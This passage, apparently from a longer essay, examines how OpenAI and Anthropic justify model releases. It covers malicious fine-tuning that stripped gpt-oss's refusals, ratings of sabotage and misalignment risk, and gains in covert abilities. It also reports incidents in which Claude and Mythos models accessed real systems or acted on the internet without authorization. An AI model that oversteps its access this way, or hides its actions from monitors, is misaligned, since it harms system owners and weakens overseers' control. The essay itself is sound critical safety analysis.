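Stein-Perlman mainly complained that developers did not explain why their results showed a model was safe. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices make known biological threats. Its model o3 did well on one of four biology tests and matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain why these results put o3 just below the threshold rather than above it. For cybersecurity, OpenAI said its models did not succeed often enough on professional-level exercises to be dangerous. One of these models, Deep Research, had solved 70 percent of the exercises, and OpenAI had not said what score would be too high.

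OpenAI could cite the trial by Hong and colleagues in its defense on biology, since the trial shows that a model can score well on written tests without being much help in the laboratory. But OpenAI did not have those results when it released o3, so they do not repair its original argument.

Stein-Perlman asked developers to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds. Doing so should take little effort, and it would set the standard before the results came in. The DOE lost that advantage when it replaced its siting guidelines. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares developers' reports on chemical and biological tests with a proposed reporting standard, also calls for more openness where reporting is limited.

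Developers have since addressed part of this. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card groups its tests by the threshold they bear on. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report presents its case on misalignment (the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend) as eight numbered claims, so a reader who disagrees can at least identify which claim they think is wrong. One claim, that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong, corresponds to the hardest step in Clymer's outline.

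Anthropic has also moved away from treating thresholds as simple pass-or-fail tests. Its February 2026 safety policy puts more weight on overall assessments of risk, according to *Section 2*, a third party's summary of part of the Mythos Preview card. This makes it easier for Anthropic to admit uncertainty, but harder for outsiders to know in advance which result would stop a release. The verdict on Opus 5.5 is more informative because Anthropic named continuing weaknesses as a reason for it, and that reason will no longer apply if a later model doesn't have them.

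## Do AI release decisions rest on short records and on judgment?

According to Anthropic, METR had ten business days to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. If a company runs such a model for a year and then replaces it, the model is in use for about 26 times as long as the test. At Yucca Mountain, the DOE had to cover a period about 12,000 times as long as one of its "long-term" experiments. For a model on the developer's own computers, the gap between the test period and the period of use is therefore fairly small, and the developer can change or withdraw the model if something goes wrong.

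Once a developer publishes a model's weights, however, people can keep copies indefinitely and modify them with tools that did not exist when the developer ran its tests.

### An attack on OpenAI's own model

OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025, when it was preparing to publish the weights of two models called gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how the company first trained its own model to be as dangerous as possible, which they call malicious fine-tuning.

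Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the published version refused unsafe requests. This rate is of little use in judging a model whose refusals anyone can train away. On one test about creating biological threats, the gpt-oss model that OpenAI planned to publish scored zero because it refused to answer. After malicious fine-tuning, it scored higher than experts, who score roughly 20 percent.

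Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, good data and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the desired output. Rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests brought its refusals close to zero, with little loss of ability. For biology, they also trained it to use a web browser and find errors planted by another model in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and saved the professional-level ones for the final test. They did not try to make it better at AI research, because they thought it was far from dangerous in that area and that a little more training would hardly change that.

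They compared the fine-tuned model with OpenAI's o3 and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On the company's biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. It was generally the best of the open-weight models, usually by a small margin. In separate tests by SecureBio, it was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's model with a browser. It never beat o3 at cybersecurity, and no model could complete an attack on any of five practice networks without hints.

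Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available but would not significantly advance them. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and found that the model had not reached High capability in either field, even after this training. OpenAI then published the weights.

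This was a serious search for danger by people with better tools than most attackers have. But the claim that the model was below the High threshold depended on a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had also placed below High without explaining what score would have been too high. If o3 was actually above the threshold, a model that scored slightly worse could be too.

OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open-weight models was cautious in one respect. OpenAI did not fine-tune the other models, so it probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them and overestimated how much gpt-oss would add.

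### What the study can show about later attacks

Malicious fine-tuning resembles the corrosion tests in which a year in hotter water stands in for many years underground. OpenAI carried out one expensive attack to stand in for many cheaper ones by later attackers. The substitution works only if those attackers use much the same method with less money or skill, rather than find a different one.

Falling prices also weaken the result. Suppose the cost of a given amount of training halves every year. After five years, an attack that cost a million dollars would cost about $31,000, and a million dollars would buy 32 times as much training as OpenAI assumed.

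But more training may not help much. In cybersecurity, the special training raised scores so little that chance could explain the difference. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as poor time management or giving up too soon on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways of drawing out its abilities, and none added more than four percentage points. This suggests that the model's own abilities limited its scores, and that limit would also make later attacks harder.

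However, all of these methods came from one company in one year. Wallace and colleagues list several methods they did not try, including training on previously unknown flaws in real software and dividing an attack among several cooperating copies of a model. They also suggest that someone could restore the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They found some evidence that this would not easily make the model more capable, since gpt-oss did about as well on biology as a similar model trained on more of that data.

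An attacker could also have the model try repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75 percent of them. They thought so many failures would deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system, but that a well-funded attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts.

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that someone finds a method that makes a published model dangerous. The chance that someone has found one after ten years is

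1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40 percent

A developer that learned of such a method could withdraw a hosted model, but not the copies of an open-weight one.

The danger an open-weight model adds also shrinks if better ones appear, because attackers then have less reason to use it. But every developer can make this argument for its own release. Ten releases that each add three points to what attackers can already do add thirty points in total, even though each developer could truthfully call its own contribution small. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say that developers should consider the total danger as well as the amount each release adds. They expected that even small open-weight models might eventually reach High.

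Their finding does not extend to newer open-weight models such as Meta's Muse Glimmer or Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6, both released in 2026. Each would need its own test against whatever was available at the time.

### The argument from past releases

Developers can also point out that earlier models did no visible harm. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed "Experience with prior models" among its reasons for thinking its models pose little danger of sabotage, along with arguments about how it trains them.

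An argument from a clean record can be a good one. It requires that people would have noticed the harm, that they had time to notice it, and that the new model resembles the old ones in whatever could cause it. All three conditions may hold if a company releases a slightly cheaper version of a model that millions of people have used for a year. Even then, by the rule of three, 30 releases without a catastrophe cannot rule out a 10 percent chance of one at each release.

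Anthropic's own records show that harm can easily go unnoticed. On July 30, 2026, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were taking part in security tests without their usual cyber safeguards, and reached the internet because someone had misconfigured the test environment.

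Anthropic had found the first three incidents by using AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. But the search left out some transcripts that should have been included. Anthropic found these in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and among them was a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

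On February 10, Anthropic published a report arguing that the risk of Opus 4.6 contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was "very low but not negligible". By then, an early version of the model had broken into someone else's system, but the company did not find out for another six months. The break-in was not a catastrophe, so it doesn't refute the report, but it shows that the company's record was worse than it looked.

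The argument gets weaker when the new model is more capable. A bridge that has carried a thousand cars is probably safe for the next car, but its record is poor evidence about a truck twenty times as heavy. Similarly, if making a weapon takes ten difficult steps, a model that can help with nine of them may leave the same clean record as a model that can help with none. Nobody could tell from that record that the next model could help with all ten.

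A more capable model may also be better at hiding what it does. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as the earlier Mythos Preview on LinuxArena, one of its tests of covert abilities, but no better on another, SHADE-Arena. If models are getting harder to catch, a clean record from recent months is weaker evidence than an equally clean one from a year earlier.

### What "very low" rests on

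Anthropic sums up the danger from misalignment in a few words.

| Date | What Anthropic was rating | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview |
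| August 2026 | All its models, in a risk report | Low |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low |

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which METR reviewed independently, gave the first rating. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview gave the April rating, and later ratings referred back to it.

The rating of Opus 5 depended heavily on such a comparison. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already rated very low, and that its behavior was no more worrying. Anthropic also had direct evidence from an automated behavior audit, in which Opus 5 did better than any earlier Claude model, and from monitoring, which found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of the responses checked.

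Comparing a new model with an old one is reasonable, but small differences can accumulate over successive models, as they can with open-weight releases. On Anthropic's index of general capability, Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 (the same model as Fable 5) scored 161.3, with 95 percent intervals about nine and eight points wide, respectively. If each of five successive models were really two points better than the last, no single comparison would clearly show the improvement, but the fifth would be ten points better than the original model.

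In May, Anthropic concluded that the risks from Claude Opus 4.8 remained low because the model did not advance beyond Mythos Preview. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that the company's "reassurance outruns the evidence" in places, but does not claim that the model was unsafe.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its assessment of the most serious risks from "very low" to "low". The change came within weeks of the Opus 5 release, and Anthropic attributes it to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. In one, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4, Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet after testers had deliberately given it access.

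The August rating covered models already in use, so the change was mainly in what Anthropic knew about them. A good judge of risk should revise an opinion when new evidence arrives, but this evidence was incomplete. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the institute's incident when it published the report. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that offensive hacking had no chapter or formal rating, although it accounted for more of the report's changes than anything else.

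Shrader-Frechette complained that the DOE's experts presented opinions as precise probabilities. Anthropic's risk ratings have no numbers, so they avoid false precision, but nobody can check how well calibrated they are. In June, Anthropic corrected the summary of its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The summary had described the alignment risk as "low", but the rating in a later section was "very low". If those terms had meant, say, one chance in 100 and one in 1,000, readers would have known that the summary overstated the risk by a factor of ten. Without numbers, they cannot tell how large the error was, or how much the risk rose in August.

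### When the tests no longer rule anything out

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI research, which a model crosses if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically speeds up progress. The company used to give models a set of research tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them could not be near the threshold. But Opus 5 beat the top human standard on all but two of the tasks, and Anthropic acknowledged that the set no longer showed that the model was below the threshold.

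It did not conclude that Opus 5 had crossed the threshold, and even a perfect score would not have shown that. Similarly, failing a driving test shows that someone isn't ready to be a racing driver, but passing doesn't show that they are.

The company relied on its employees' judgment instead. For both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, it said the most significant factor was that staff had used the model extensively in their daily work and did not find it close to replacing them. This evidence has some advantages over a test, since it comes from real work, covers many kinds of task, and includes problems that no test designer thought of. But outsiders cannot reproduce it, and the people making the judgment work for the company that wants to release the model.

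A staff survey shows why such judgments are hard to use. In April 2026, Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI at all. The typical answer was about four times, while the company estimated that its overall progress was less than twice as fast. METR suspected that the staff had overestimated, according to its review of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic published.

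Both figures could still be right, because faster work on some tasks leaves everything else to wait for. If AI makes a share s of the work go four times as fast and does not affect the rest, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/4)

If AI makes a share s of the work four times as fast, overall progress is 1.6 times as fast when s is one half and twice as fast when s is two thirds. The survey's fourfold figure is above the twofold threshold for dramatic acceleration, so the survey alone could not rule it out. Anthropic also had to claim that much of its progress depends on things AI does not speed up.

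If METR is right, the staff's mistake was on the cautious side for this purpose, because people who overestimate how much a model helps them should, if anything, also overestimate its ability to replace them. They might still underestimate that ability for other reasons, such as pride in their work.

Anthropic has since added a test that could contradict its staff's judgment. In CoBench, a model gets the company's code, logs and messages from a past moment and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic expects a model able to replace its researchers to score at least 85 percent, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that. Because Anthropic stated the figure openly, outsiders can see what result would count against its view.

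METR reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an employee, and added three tests of its own. It judged the model "likely unable to fully and reliably automate R&D" on major projects lasting several weeks. METR could not watch the model carry out many such projects in ten business days, so it had to reason from shorter tasks. The model did well on tasks with quick, clear feedback but performed below expert level when the work required judgment. METR used the words "likely" and "tentatively" because its evidence was indirect.

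### Three runs against the scores

Anthropic's assessment of biological weapons risk relied on judgment in a different way. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on automated biology tests, and sometimes slightly better. But Anthropic judged Opus 5 less capable than Mythos 5 of helping to develop new weapons, and so below the CB-2 threshold, partly because of a small experiment.

Each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan a project to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Anthropic ran an early version of Opus 5 twice. In one run, it gave up on part of the goal and produced 17 unranked designs, and in the other it produced no designs and had no output at all for the last eight hours.

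If both models completed the project half the time, the chance of one success by Mythos 5 and two failures by Opus 5 would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. If Mythos 5 always succeeded and Opus 5 always failed, it would be 100 percent. The result therefore favors the largest possible difference between the models over no difference by 8 to 1. This is useful evidence, but three runs are too few to show how large the difference is.

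Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, was not convinced. He complained about elicitation, arguing that what matters is what a skilled user could get out of the model, and that no such user would let it sit idle for eight hours of an expensive study. Anthropic itself had written that even experts find it difficult to get the most scientific help out of a model. It also did not think Opus 5 was more capable than Mythos 5, so it skipped the trials with human participants that might have tested this judgment.

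In February, Mowshowitz agreed in *Claude Opus 4.6* with releasing that model, but he thought Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and might not reach the right answer on Opus 5.

### Putting numbers on the judgments

A developer could make such judgments easier to examine by dividing a risk into steps and asking experts for a range at each step. Suppose, for illustration, that they expect between 1 and 10 groups a year to try to make a biological weapon with a model's help. They think the model would supply what a group lacks in 1 to 10 percent of cases, and that 1 to 10 percent of the groups it helped would go on to cause a catastrophe. Multiplying the lowest figures, and then the highest, gives

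1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10,000 a year

10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 10 a year

The highest figure is 1,000 times the lowest, as it was in the study of volcanoes near Yucca Mountain. This range overstates the uncertainty if the experts' errors are independent, because their estimates are unlikely to be too high at every step or too low at every step. If each step's range has a 90 percent chance of being right, a standard calculation narrows the combined range to between about 1 in 2,300 and 1 in 43. But if one mistaken assumption, such as too much faith in written biology tests, affects every step, the wider range better reflects the uncertainty.

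Giving both ranges would let critics dispute a particular number and let researchers replace some of the guesses with data, though neither range would settle whether to release the model. A laboratory trial with novices, for example, could help estimate how often a model would supply what a group lacks. Data on how many groups would try are much harder to find.

### Where AI models differ from a repository

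Unlike the geologists, AI experts can find out fairly soon whether their predictions were right. Someone who predicts next year's AI benchmark scores will know within months. So far, forecasters have often underestimated how fast these scores would rise.

This underestimate of progress is more informative than the seven missed ranges in the WASH-1400 reactor study, because the direction of the error is known. A developer who expects the next model to stay below a threshold should allow for progress again being faster than expected. But benchmark scores are not the same as danger, and an expert who learns to forecast them well may still be a poor judge of the chance of a catastrophe, because experts can't practice forecasting catastrophes in the same way.

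Testers can also repeat AI tests easily. Anthropic gave each model eight attempts at designing RNA sequences and could have run eight more the next day, whereas the DOE had only one mountain to study. Repeating a test reduces the effect of chance on the results, but it doesn't reveal a danger that every version of the test leaves out.

A developer can change or switch off a hosted model, which is the most important difference from a sealed repository. This lets the developer act on weaker evidence than the DOE needed, as long as it notices problems quickly and the harm is reversible. Neither condition is certain to hold. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January break-in, and switching off a model would not take back weapon instructions it had already given. If someone steals the weights, a hosted model becomes as hard to recall as an open-weight one.

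Releasing a model's weights is harder to reverse than burying the waste would have been, because the DOE planned to keep the waste retrievable for a time and nobody can retrieve published weights. Developers also face attackers who look for exactly the methods that the developers failed to test, whereas the people who studied the rock at Yucca Mountain had no such opponent.

An AI developer also loses less by holding back a model than the DOE would have lost by giving up the site, because the developer can train another model, while the DOE had no other site after 1987. According to Axios, Anthropic said in August that it did not plan to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than its best Mythos model, yet it was not broadly slowing its development work.
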